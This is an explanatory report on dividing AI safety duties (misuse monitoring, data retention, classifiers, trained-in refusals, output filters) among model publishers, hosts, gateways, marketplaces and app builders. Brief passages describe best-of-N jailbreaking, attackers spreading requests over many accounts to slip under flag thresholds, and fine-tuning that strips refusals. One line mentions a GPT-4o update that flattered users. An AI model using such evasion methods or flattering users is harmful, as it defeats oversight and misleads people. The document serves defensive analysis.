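# Dividing safety duties among AI model publishers, hosts, gateways and app builders

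## The parties between a model and its users

A person who uses an AI product usually deals with one company, but several may help produce the answer. A language model is a large set of learned numbers, called weights, which software uses to turn a request into an answer. One company trains the weights, another may run them on its machines, a third may pass requests along, and a fourth builds the product that people use. Any of them might check requests for misuse, refuse some, keep records, report incidents or close accounts. Dividing these safety duties sensibly requires knowing where each company sits between the model and its users, and what information it receives.

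*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) traces these chains to two decades of outsourcing in machine learning, which sped up after 2022, when general-purpose models spared companies the cost of training their own. It draws the chain as a graph, with a node for each model or dataset and an arrow wherever one is used to make another. A company in the graph typically knows what went directly into its own component and sometimes what came before that, but rarely the whole chain. Control is also spread across companies, so a supplier may update a model in a way that the company using it cannot undo. The graph leaves out computing, so it does not show the companies that run models and carry requests. Their knowledge of the chain is also limited, because they too deal mostly with their immediate neighbours.

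### Who the parties are

The developer trains the model. If the developer keeps the weights and sells access, the model is closed, like OpenAI's main GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is open-weight and the developer is a weight publisher, like the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

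Publishers put their model files in a repository. The largest is Hugging Face, which grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, by its own count (Hugging Face, 2026). A publisher there can "gate" a model, so that people must request access before they download it. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the publisher then receives each applicant's username and email address, and can ask for more. Only individual users can get access, not whole organisations, so the publisher may have just one employee's name for a company with thousands of customers. After the download, neither the publisher nor the repository has any technical control over the copy.

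An inference host runs models on its own machines and answers requests for customers. One example is Baseten, whose models include the open-weight Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, according to Hugging Face. Hosts also choose how precisely to store a model's weights. Many use fewer bits per number to save memory, which can make some answers worse, so two hosts offering the same model may give somewhat different results.

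A cloud marketplace, such as Amazon Bedrock, sells access to other companies' models alongside its own cloud services. A gateway passes requests from many customers to many hosts through one connection. The largest gateway, OpenRouter (2026), reported in August, when it joined the payments company Stripe, that it was processing more than 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a day for over 10 million developers and companies. *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round* (Capelouto, 2026) describes the startup TrustedRouter as one of a growing number of competitors that promise businesses lower costs and less dependence on any one model maker.

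The last party is the app builder, the company that puts a model into a product and deals with the people who use it. OpenRouter counts more than 250,000 apps on its gateway, including Replit, whose product turns a person's idea into a working app.

One company may fill several of these roles. Hugging Face runs a model repository, acts as a gateway to outside hosts, and hosts some models itself, mostly smaller ones. OpenAI sells access to closed models and has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Google develops closed models, publishes the open-weight Gemma family and runs the Vertex marketplace. What Google can see or do depends on which role it plays for a given request.

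### Five routes from model to user

In the shortest commercial route, an app builder opens an account with the developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI, and sends it requests directly. The developer receives all the text but may know little about who wrote it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that app builders attach a scrambled identifier for each end user, or a session number for visitors who have not logged in.

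An app builder can buy the same closed model through a cloud marketplace. The requests then go to the marketplace's machines, and the model's developer may see none of them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, if AWS, Amazon's cloud business, stores requests and answers, it does not share them with the outside companies whose models it sells. Developers can still set conditions for these platforms. For example, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of data storage for Mythos-class models on every platform that offers them.

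When a host runs an open-weight model, the publisher receives none of the requests, though it trained the model and may have written rules into the licence. Several competing hosts often serve the same model, so a customer whom one host turns away can try another.

A gateway can sit between the app builder and the host for either kind of model, so the host's direct customer is often the gateway.

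The last route is self-hosting, which means running an open-weight model on machines one controls. Much of it depends on llama.cpp, a free program that loads the weights, manages memory and does the arithmetic for each token. Georgi Gerganov began it in March 2023 so that Meta's LLaMA models could run on ordinary processors. By storing each weight in as few as four bits, it could fit a model of 7 billion weights into an ordinary computer's memory. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied 7,681 changes to the program and found that it now supports 17 kinds of hardware and underlies popular desktop tools such as Ollama and LM Studio. No host or gateway sees a self-hosted request. However, llama.cpp can download models directly from the Hugging Face repository, and its founding team joined that company in February 2026, so Hugging Face still has influence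 over the software and the download, but not over the requests.

### One request through a gateway

A small company might sell a coding assistant that uses an open-weight model through OpenRouter. A user might ask the assistant to find out whether a login page will accept a long list of guessed passwords.

The company's server assembles the request, which contains the user's words, the earlier conversation, the company's standing instructions to the model, and descriptions of the tools the model may call, such as one that runs programs. The server attaches a key that identifies the company's OpenRouter account. It can also add a string that stands for the end user, as OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains. OpenRouter's *App Attribution* describes optional labels that give the product's web address, its name and a category such as "ide-extension" or "legal". The company writes the string and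 the labels itself.

OpenRouter then picks a host. It rules out any that the customer's privacy settings exclude and compares the rest on price, speed, spare capacity, reliability and whether their tool calls are well formed. It then draws one at random, with the odds favouring the better hosts. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the company measures all this from recent traffic, so the choice shifts within minutes when a host slows down. The chosen host gets the full text but not the user string, which OpenRouter mixes into a scrambled identity before sending anything on. If the app builder supplied no string, all of its users share one identity at the host, and a block that one of them triggers can apply to the whole account.

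The host runs the model and returns the answer. If it fails, OpenRouter picks again from the remaining hosts. Later messages in the same conversation go to the same host while it has the earlier part cached, and may go to another host after that. A request normally includes the conversation so far, so each host can read the earlier messages but may never see how the conversation ended.

In this case the answer is probably a tool call, which is a structured instruction to run a certain program on a certain address. The model only writes the instruction. The coding assistant's software executes it and sends the result back as a new request. The gateway and the host can therefore read the instruction and any result sent back, but only the app builder and the owner of the login page can observe the effect. Some tools start outside the app builder's software. OpenRouter, for example, offers a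 web search that starts from its side.

OpenRouter records details such as the number of tokens and the delay for every request. By default it does not store the text, with a few exceptions such as suspected child sexual abuse material. The table lists what each party on these routes normally holds.

| Party | Text of request and answer | Paying account | End user's identity | Purpose of the product | Tool calls | Activity of other customers |
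|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight publisher | None | None; downloaders' names if the model is gated | None | None, unless downloaders state it | None | Download counts only |
| Closed-model developer, selling directly | All | App builder's | Scrambled identifier, if the app sends one | What the text reveals or the customer declares | The call and any returned result | All its direct customers |
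| Cloud marketplace | All | App builder's | Little, unless the app sends it | What the text reveals or the customer declares | The call and any returned result | All its customers for the model |
| Host behind a gateway | All, for the requests it serves | Gateway's, or the app builder's own | Scrambled identity, sometimes shared by a whole app | What the text reveals | The call and any returned result | All requests it serves, from any source |
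| Gateway | All, in passing; stored only in some cases | App builder's | Optional string chosen by the app | Optional labels chosen by the app | The call and any returned result | Records of all its customers, across all hosts |
| App builder | All | Its own, and its users' accounts | Whatever it collects at sign-up | Full | The call, the result and often the effect | Only its own users |

A self-hosting company holds everything in the app builder's row, and no party above it holds any of it. The other rows show a tradeoff between knowing individual users well and seeing activity across many apps. The app builder knows most about a given user but nothing about what that user does in other products. A gateway or a large host could notice ten apps sending the same odd request on the same afternoon, but it may not know who is asking or why. The table says "normally" because contracts and settings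 change many cells.

### Bring-your-own-key

Under one such setting, called bring-your-own-key, the customer opens its own account with a host and gives the gateway the key. The gateway still carries the requests, but the host bills the customer directly. Customers do this to control their costs and limits, or to use terms they negotiated with the host. OpenRouter charges 5% of its usual price for requests sent this way, after a free monthly allowance.

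When a customer uses its own API key through a gateway, the host knows which company it is serving, which the ordinary gateway route may hide. Often this is true of only some of the customer's requests. Under the default described in OpenRouter's *Bring your own API Keys*, OpenRouter retries a request that fails on the customer's key, using capacity it shares among its customers. One product's traffic can therefore reach the same host under both the customer's account and the gateway's. A customer that wants to use only its own account has to change that setting.

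OpenRouter, a gateway, cannot see the agreement between the customer and the host, so it asks the customer to declare, for example, whether the host has promised not to store requests. It acts on that declaration without checking it.

How the customer uses the key determines whether the gateway sees the text. Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing* describes requests that pass through Hugging Face, which swaps in the customer's key. Hugging Face's announcement about Baseten describes calls with a customer's own key going straight to the host. Anyone dividing up duties should find out which arrangement the app builder uses, since the gateway cannot check the text in a direct call.

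Some app builders also let end users supply their own API keys. Raycast, a desktop assistant, has a *Bring Your Own Key* feature that lets users connect a key from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or OpenRouter and pay for their own usage. The paying account then belongs to the end user, and a user who connects an OpenRouter key also adds a gateway between Raycast and the model.

### Three questions to ask of each party

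For each safety problem, it helps to ask whether a given party can see the problem, can act on it, and knows enough about the context to judge it.

In the password example, the host can see the request and can refuse it or block the identity behind it. But the host cannot easily judge the request, because a security tester hired by the site's owner would write much the same words as a thief. The app builder can also see the request, can close the user's account, and is better placed than the host to ask for proof that the owner agreed. OpenRouter can see the request as it passes through and can cut off the app builder's account, but that would also cut off every innocent user of the assistant. The weight publisher cannot see, judge or act on the request, though it could have trained the model before release to be wary of such requests.

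The questions are about what each party can do. A host may be able to read every request but read none in practice, and some arrangements, such as a promise not to store text, limit it to reading requests while it serves them. Some writers also argue that responsibility should follow control, a separate claim that needs its own defence.

The questions also help find gaps, which are duties that no party holds or that fall to a party unable to carry them out. Suppose the coding assistant's contracts make the host responsible for cutting off individual abusers, but the assistant sends no user string. All of the assistant's users then look like one customer to the host, which can block only the entire product or nobody. Even though the contracts assign the duty, the person guessing passwords keeps their access unless the host is willing to shut out everyone else.

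## Deciding who watches for misuse

No single company has all the facts needed to judge a request like the one about guessed passwords, so the companies have to divide monitoring according to what it takes to detect each kind of misuse.

### What each party can detect

Some requests, most clearly those for sexual images of children, break the rules in any context. Any party that handles the text can catch them with a classifier, a separate program that labels requests or answers as allowed or forbidden. The classifier can run while the host serves the request, so it doesn't need stored text. AWS checks images on Bedrock this way.

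Other misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Each version may look like an odd but harmless question. To notice the attempt, a company has to store earlier requests and link them to the same account. A closed-model developer or a host can do this for its direct customers, and an app builder can do it for each of its users.

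Larger operations spread their requests over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples, and its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of business customers' credentials, which makes an attacker's requests appear to come from an honest company. Only a party with many customers is likely to notice such a campaign, and even then an attacker can buy Claude from Anthropic, Amazon and Google at once, so that each sees only some of the requests.

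The password test belongs to a different group of uses, those that are harmful only in some contexts. Seeing more traffic does little to settle such cases, so a host or marketplace usually has to ask the app builder, which can answer only if it knows something about its users. AWS emails such questions to the address on the customer's account and may suspend a customer that does not reply.

### Scanning ten million requests

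An invented example shows how much a host can learn by scanning. Suppose it serves 10 million requests a day, including 200 harmful ones, 10 from each of 20 accounts. The host's classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

On an average day the host gets 180 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 2 flags in 100 point to real misuse. If each flag took three minutes to review, the host would need more than 60 reviewers working eight-hour days, and they would spend nearly all their time on innocent customers.

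Counting flags by account removes most of this work. Suppose the harmless requests come from a million honest accounts, about ten from each, and false flags occur independently. There are 120 ways to choose three requests out of ten, so the chance that an honest account gets three false flags is about 120 × 0.001³, or roughly 1 in 8 million. A harmful account averages nine flags.

| Flags in one day | Honest accounts, out of 1,000,000 | Harmful accounts, out of 20 |
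|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | about 9,960 | 20 |
| 2 or more | about 45 | 20 |
| 3 or more | about 0.12 | 20 |

With a threshold of three flags, the host finds all 20 harmful accounts and accuses an honest one about once every eight days. A real host would also have to adjust for request volume, since an honest account that sends 1,000 requests a day has an 8% chance of reaching three false flags.

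The method works only if the host can tell accounts apart. If all the requests come through a gateway that uses a single account, the host sees more than 10,000 flags on that account. The host can then only block everyone or do nothing, unless the gateway passes on a scrambled ID for each user, as OpenRouter can.

The gateway could also count flags per customer, since it knows its customers, but it would need the flags. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) allows suspension for violations that OpenRouter detects or that a model's provider reports to it. When a route includes a gateway, the host should therefore be responsible for sending its flags back with enough detail for the gateway to match each one to an account.

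A careful attacker can defeat the threshold by sending one harmful request from each of 200 accounts. About 180 of those accounts would then have one flag each, as would almost 10,000 honest accounts. To find the attacker's accounts, the host would have to compare the requests themselves, for example by looking for the same unusual target in many accounts.

False flags also cluster, because a classifier trained to spot hacking will flag a security firm's ordinary work day after day. Suppose the 10,000 false flags all come from 2,000 accounts belonging to security firms and similar customers, because the classifier wrongly flags half of what they send. Its error rate over all traffic is still 0.1%, but about 1,890 of these honest accounts now reach three flags, so only about one accused account in 95 is harmful. Raising the threshold to eight flags would still catch about 110 honest accounts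 and would miss one or two of the harmful ones.

The host can compare each account's activity with its history, which helps when a firm has always drawn flags. This helps less if a thief uses the firm's stolen credentials, because flagged requests are normal for that account. Someone who knows what the firm's clients hired it to do has to review the requests.

Counting flags requires only a running tally for each account, but comparing requests across accounts, or letting a person check a flag the next day, requires someone to keep the text of the requests.

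### Storing the text: Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock

Many companies buy models through Bedrock because AWS has kept their text away from the models' developers. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, that guarantee got Bedrock through companies' purchasing and legal reviews. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and AWS offered it on Bedrock the same day, but on terms that require sharing inference data with Anthropic. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for approved partners, but adds safeguards around hacking and biology.

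At launch, customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only by switching their account to a setting called `provider_data_share`. AWS explained in its launch post that this setting let it store requests and answers and share them with Anthropic, the model's developer, which required 30 days of storage and human review. AWS warned that customers' data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

Anthropic's reason was that it could not see some misuse in a single exchange. It wanted its classifiers to look across many requests, so somebody had to store the requests for a while. The invented example supports this for attackers who spread their requests over many accounts. The case is weaker for an attacker who repeatedly triggers the classifier from one account, since a count of those triggers would expose that person without the stored text. Anthropic's explanations give no figures on how much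 misuse the stored text has exposed, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the 30 days of storage help.

The two companies also described the arrangement differently. AWS warned that the data would leave its boundary, while Anthropic wrote in its policy that Bedrock customers' stored data would stay with AWS. Chris Farris, an analyst at the security research firm Securosis, suggested that both could be true if the text stayed in Amazon's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and a few approved reviewers read it there. He complained that neither company had given a straight answer in writing.

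Farris mainly objected that Bedrock had stopped being a neutral place between companies and model developers. Anthropic would become one of the outside firms handling a customer's data, so the customer would have to amend its data-processing agreements and review its legal basis for each use. InfoQ quoted a healthcare user who had a contract with AWS, but not with Anthropic, covering patient data as US law requires, and a German user who called the change a "deal breaker". TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported that Microsoft had limited its own employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the storage rule.

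Farris also worried about the US CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can demand data that American companies hold abroad. This point is weaker, because AWS is an American company too and was already subject to the law. His complaint about the controls is stronger. A single command changed the setting for a whole account, and anyone with the right kind of key could issue it. Customers' security tools might miss the change because AWS recorded it in a different log from most Bedrock activity. At launch, AWS published instructions for turning sharing on, but it published instructions for blocking it across a company later.

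The model was available for only three days before Anthropic withdrew it on 12 June to comply with a US export control order. It returned to Bedrock on 1 July, according to *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) by Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy whose engineers test new AWS features. A Classmethod engineer tried the model again on 5 July and found the setting was still `provider_data_share` (*I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock*).

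When AWS launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it asked customers to choose a different setting, `aws_review`, under which Amazon staff do the human review inside AWS's boundary and Anthropic receives nothing. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows one account that had been on `provider_data_share` since 9 June and moved to `aws_review` on 1 September. The next day, *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, noted that AWS had deleted the sentence about transferring content to Anthropic for abuse detection. ConductAtlas still told customers that opting in would send their content to Anthropic, but Amazon's documentation contradicts this.

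AWS's *Data retention* gives the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. AWS keeps requests and answers for up to 30 days and does not share them with Anthropic. It runs automated checks on all of this text, and its staff may read what a classifier flags. If a customer has forbidden storage, Bedrock refuses the request. AWS stores the text in the region that processes the request, which may differ from the one where the customer sent it.

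AWS now calls `provider_data_share` a legacy setting and says that AWS "does not share your content with model providers today". Accounts on that setting still work, but their owners have given a permission that AWS could use if it resumed sharing. A company that wants its consent to match current practice can switch to `aws_review`. AWS's statement covers only the present, so it does not settle whether Anthropic read any Bedrock customer's text between June and September.

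The change resolves the neutrality objection, at least for Bedrock. Farris's worry that one command can change a whole account still applies, though customers can now limit review to one project on one of Bedrock's two connections, or block the setting across the company. Anthropic is probably less able to detect misuse under the new arrangement, because it can no longer count on comparing Bedrock traffic with requests it receives directly. AWS is now mainly responsible for noticing a campaign on Bedrock.

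### Who reviews the flags

A classifier only marks text as suspicious, so someone must decide whether it shows misuse. When customers buy the Fable models directly from Anthropic, a small group of approved Anthropic reviewers makes that decision. By default, no employee can read a stored conversation. A reviewer can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

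Many regulated companies did not want reviewers from Anthropic or AWS. Lawyers, banks and drug companies hold material that only certain people may read, and their own staff already have the clearance. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced alongside Fable 5.1. Wells Fargo was one of the banks that helped shape it. The customer can keep its traffic logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and send the flags to the customer, whose staff investigate.

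This suits the security firm in the invented example, whose managers can check a flagged request against their list of clients. It also suits a company with a dishonest employee or a stolen key, since the company wants to find the culprit. It works badly if the customer is the abuser, because the flag goes to the abuser. Anthropic limits the programme to eligible organisations, and its classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to their traffic. But its announcement does not specify what Anthropic learns when a customer receives a flag and ignores it.

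While the programme rolls out, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no storage for their own internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. On Bedrock this exception lasts until 31 December 2026. Limiting it to internal use makes sense, because a company usually knows its own employees better than it knows the public.

### Storage and review on other routes

Google Cloud's monitoring rules vary by class of model. For most of Google's own models, automated classifiers check the traffic, and Google may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, during which authorised staff can read them. Customers who have negotiated a master agreement are exempt from this storage by default, so Google may keep less evidence about some of its largest customers than about small ones. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on hacking, Google may store prompts and responses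 for up to 30 days inside the customer's environment. It breaks them into anonymised fragments, called shingles, to look for patterns of use.

Google applies stricter rules to the outside models it classes as "Advanced AI", which include every version of Claude Fable and GPT Astra. Customers must accept a safety addendum, and Google then stores all their prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Google still tells Fable 5 customers on its page that they must enable sharing with Anthropic, but under Anthropic's policy the stored data stays in Google's cloud. Bedrock had much the same contradiction in June. Companies that care whether their data is shared with Anthropic should get the answer from Google in writing.

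OpenAI stores abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default when customers buy from it directly, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. These logs may contain requests, answers and classifier results. The table compares the main routes before any special agreement.

| Route | Text stored for abuse checks | Usual limit | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, from Anthropic | All | 30 days | Automated systems; approved Anthropic reviewers for flagged text |
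| Claude Fable, on Bedrock | All | 30 days | Automated systems; AWS staff for flagged text |
| OpenAI's closed models, on Bedrock | Flagged text | 30 days | Automated systems |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b, on Bedrock | None | None | Nobody after the request ends |
| Most Gemini models, on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts | 90 days | Google staff |
| Claude Fable and GPT Astra, on Google Cloud | All | 30 days | Automated systems; Google staff for flagged prompts |
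| OpenAI's closed models, from OpenAI | All | 30 days | OpenAI |
| Any model, through OpenRouter's enterprise service | None at the gateway, unless the customer opts in | None by default | The host, under its own rules |

The rules for storing requests depend on where a customer buys access as much as on the model. If a company uses one of OpenAI's closed models through Bedrock, only its flagged requests are stored, whereas all of them are stored if it buys from OpenAI. So if a contract only says that "the model provider" is responsible for monitoring, the parties may later disagree about who was supposed to hold the evidence. The contract should name the company that stores the text when access is bought that way.

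OpenRouter's enterprise customers can turn on prompt logging, which is off by default. Doing so also gives OpenRouter a broad licence to the text, including the right to sell it in anonymised form, so a company might refuse logging for reasons unrelated to safety.

OpenRouter also runs a model that sorts inputs into categories for its public usage rankings. By default it does not store the inputs afterwards or link the categories to any user or organisation, so it might notice a sudden rise in requests about hacking without being able to tell which customers sent them. Its other records include network addresses and the models each customer uses, which could help it link several accounts to one operator. An app builder that expects its gateway to notice patterns in what users ask should check whether logging is turned on.

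### Zero data retention and encrypted processing

Under zero data retention, a host does not store requests or answers after serving them. It can still run a classifier on each exchange and block it immediately, but it cannot compare texts over time or read a suspicious exchange later. It might still be able to keep a count of flags. OpenAI, for instance, excludes "customer content" from the logs of zero-retention customers but describes classifier results as metadata derived from that content.

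Zero retention also moves duties to the customer. OpenAI approves zero-retention customers individually and makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. If an app builder accepts those terms for privacy but doesn't monitor its users, nobody is looking for patterns of misuse, even though the contract assigns that job. A host should ask how the app builder will monitor its users before granting the exemption. OpenAI can also withdraw the exemption for particular models and customers when it needs to investigate a severe risk, after notifying those customers in writing. It then keeps and reviews only the text that its classifiers flag.

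Even for zero-retention customers, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its classifier marks them as possible child sexual abuse material.

Encryption offers a way to recover some of the lost ability to spot misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. In the zero-retention version, the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both, automated systems examine the text and send OpenAI the category and severity of any problem, while the customer gets the full alert.

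OpenAI can act on that signal without seeing the text, and a customer who thinks it is mistaken can choose to share the evidence. Unlike leaving review entirely to the customer, this lets the developer notice a customer who keeps triggering serious alerts. But OpenAI's staff cannot read the text to check whether an alert is false, so a security firm would have to explain itself each time its normal work set one off. The automated part must also briefly read the text unencrypted, so customers have to trust that the software lets out only the signal.

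Some hosts protect customers' text during processing as well as in storage. In confidential computing, special hardware decrypts the text only inside a protected part of the machine, where the host cannot read it. The host still knows which account is paying and the volume and timing of its requests. The text is checked for misuse only if the software inside the protected area includes a classifier and can send out a flag. A host that leaves out the classifier cannot later add one for a customer it comes to suspect without changing the software that the customer agreed to.

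### Self-hosting

When a company runs a model on its own machines, no outside party watches for misuse, so any monitoring falls to the company. It may do this better than a host could, because it knows what its users are supposed to be doing. It would have to install its own classifier, decide how long to keep logs and appoint someone to review what the classifier flags. A company that moves from a commercial host to its own machines can easily overlook these jobs, since the host may have been doing some of them without being asked.

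A person who runs a model in order to misuse it will not watch for misuse. If that person rents the machine, the cloud company knows which account is paying and how heavily the processors are being used, but it normally does not inspect what the software is doing.

Self-hosting also limits what monitoring by hosts can achieve. If a host closes someone's account for misusing an open-weight model, that person can download the model and continue unobserved, given suitable hardware, whereas a closed model's user would have to find another seller. Hosts of open-weight models can still catch people who lack the hardware or skill to run the models themselves, and can notice stolen credentials. But if someone uses a model on their own computer to help guess passwords, the first outsider who could notice is the owner of the login page.

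## Deciding who applies each safeguard

A company that notices misuse can close an account, but the harm may already be done. Other safeguards act on each request as it arrives, and the common ones are refusals trained into the model, classifiers on requests and answers, system instructions (standing text that tells the model how to behave), rate limits, tool permissions and human approval. Where a safeguard runs mostly determines which company can apply or remove it.

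*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes safeguards in the model, the serving software and the platform. Anyone who can change the model's weights can change a safeguard inside the model, such as a trained-in refusal. A safeguard in the serving software, such as a rule about which tools the model may call, keeps working when the weights change, unless the person who changed them also controls that software. Only whoever runs the platform can change a safeguard there, such as a separate classifier or a limit on each account. A company that downloads an open-weight model gets only the safeguards inside it and has to supply the rest.

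| Safeguard | Who can install it | Who can remove it | If the publisher releases the weights | If someone trains the weights further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusals | The model's developer, or a later modifier | Anyone who trains the weights | Travel with every copy | May weaken, even by accident |
| Classifiers | Any party that handles the text | The party running them | Stay behind, unless the publisher ships one and the host runs it | Keep working, but need a new test |
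| System instructions | The app builder or the host | Whoever assembles the request | Stay behind | Still reach the model, which may follow them less well |
| Rate limits | The host, gateway or app builder | The party that set them | Do not bind self-hosters | Keep working |
| Tool permissions | The party that runs the tool | The same party | Stay behind | Keep working if software enforces them |
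| Human approval | Usually the app builder | The same party | Stays behind | Keeps working if software enforces it |

Ansari also scored the readiness of twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. The evidence came from the documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less depth, AWS. A second rater scored seven of the twenty, picked at random, agreed exactly on five, and was one point more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones and 0.53 when all counted equally. Neither figure is precise, because the second rater scored only seven items.

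Fifteen of the twenty measures had a commercial basis in production, meaning at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology. That technology may still fail to stop a determined opponent, so Ansari also rated all twenty measures against developers, deployers, users and people who train a model further, each at three levels of skill and resources. Thirteen were adequate against a low-skill user, six against a mid-level one and three against the most capable. None was adequate against a state-level deployer, such as a government running a model on its own machines, and only three were partly useful.

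The second rater checked only the readiness scores, so a single person judged how well the measures work against adversaries. The pattern is unsurprising, though, because most of these measures work only if whoever runs the model cooperates. An output filter can protect a host from its users, but it can't protect a publisher from a host that chooses not to run it.

### Refusals trained into the weights

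Refusals are the only safeguard on the list that reaches everyone who runs an open-weight model, including people who run it at home. An app builder that picks a model therefore also picks its publisher's judgment about what to refuse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four safety benchmarks and found that publishers differ quite a bit in how cautious they make their models. More cautious models gave fewer harmful answers but refused more harmless requests. Each model family's level of caution stayed stable across generations and sizes.

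The models often refused harmless prompts that mentioned prominent racial and religious groups, yet models from every publisher group regularly failed to block attacks on disabled people. An app builder whose product serves disabled users would need its own classifier or instructions, whichever of these models it chose.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), a Canadian study, ran 420 multi-step attacks and argued that every app inherits the baseline safety of the model it is built on. The rate of harmful answers ranged from under 2% on the most resistant system, which is sold to developers, to roughly two-thirds on the most permissive, a consumer product. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the safeguards each company added around its model.

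Further training often weakens a model's refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that even well-meant training on material unrelated to safety can make a model more willing to give harmful answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared twelve variants of the open model OLMo 3 and found that the Instruct variant gave unsafe answers least often. The results also varied with the wording of requests and the settings used to generate answers.

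A safety score therefore applies only to one version of a model under one set of conditions. If the company selling the coding assistant trains its model further on its customers' code, the publisher's scores no longer describe the product. The publisher will not know about the extra training, so the company has to test the model again, with the instructions and settings that its product uses. This duty is separate from any legal duties that come with modifying a model.

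### Making safeguards survive further training

A publisher can try to make safeguards harder to train away, for example by adding a final round of training intended to make the model resist later changes. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, very little further training can undo current versions of this. Casper and colleagues argue that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so such methods can at most increase the amount of training and data needed.

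Filtering the original training data looks more promising. If that data contains little about a dangerous subject, later training has less to bring back. The institute, with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering was over ten times more effective at resisting hostile training than defences added afterwards, and caused no significant loss of general ability.

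Casper and colleagues describe a failed attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss, and suggest that the results depend heavily on how the developer does the filtering. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does little for simple tendencies such as toxicity or the willingness to refuse. One method used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

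Hacking is especially hard to filter out of a model's training data, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that had never read about password attacks would be little use to a security tester checking a login page. It is still unclear whether filtering can separate the two uses, so a host that offers an open-weight model for programming should assume that the model knows how to attack a website.

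Filtering also has to happen before training, so only the publisher can do it. If the filter misses something, the publisher may have to retrain the model from scratch, and the old copies stay in circulation. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A fix to an open-weight model reaches users only if each host installs it.

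### Four designs for filtering answers

Closed-model developers and marketplaces have more options than weight publishers. Ansari found that all four companies in the study filter answers, and that each had built a different filter.

Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails, which lets customers choose harm categories and set how strict to be. Anthropic runs its checks on its own servers, against its own usage policy, and does not let customers adjust them. When a check stops an answer, the customer's software receives a specific signal that it can act on. OpenAI offers a free Moderation service that app builders can call before or after calling the model. Google lets customers choose among five thresholds for each of four categories (hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material), but they cannot adjust its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information.

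| Company | Who decides whether the filter runs | What the app builder has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Guardrails) | The customer | Buy it, pick categories and set thresholds |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Handle the signal when a check stops an answer |
| OpenAI (Moderation) | The customer | Call the service and act on the result |
| Google | Google for fixed filters; the customer for adjustable ones | Choose a threshold for each category |

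The table covers only the filters in Ansari's comparison. OpenAI, for example, also runs its own classifiers for high-risk hacking on its live services, and these run even if an app builder never calls Moderation. Because of these background checks, app builders can easily assume that a host filters everything. They could move from Anthropic to Bedrock, keep the same Claude model, and expect Guardrails to be on automatically, when nobody at their company has turned it on.

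Ansari points out that a regulator who required "output filtering" would have to specify which design it meant. The same is true of a contract between an app builder and a host, because "the host will filter harmful output" could describe any row of the table, including the two in which nothing happens until the customer acts. A useful clause would specify the filter, the settings and who may change them.

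Google also runs its own classifier for suspected child sexual abuse material on images that customers send to the Claude models it hosts, separately from Anthropic's filtering. Two companies may therefore check the same picture. This adds little burden and protects against a failure by either, but an app builder could lose the second check without noticing when it moves to another marketplace. Each marketplace decides what to add, so the app builder should ask which checks apply every time it changes route.

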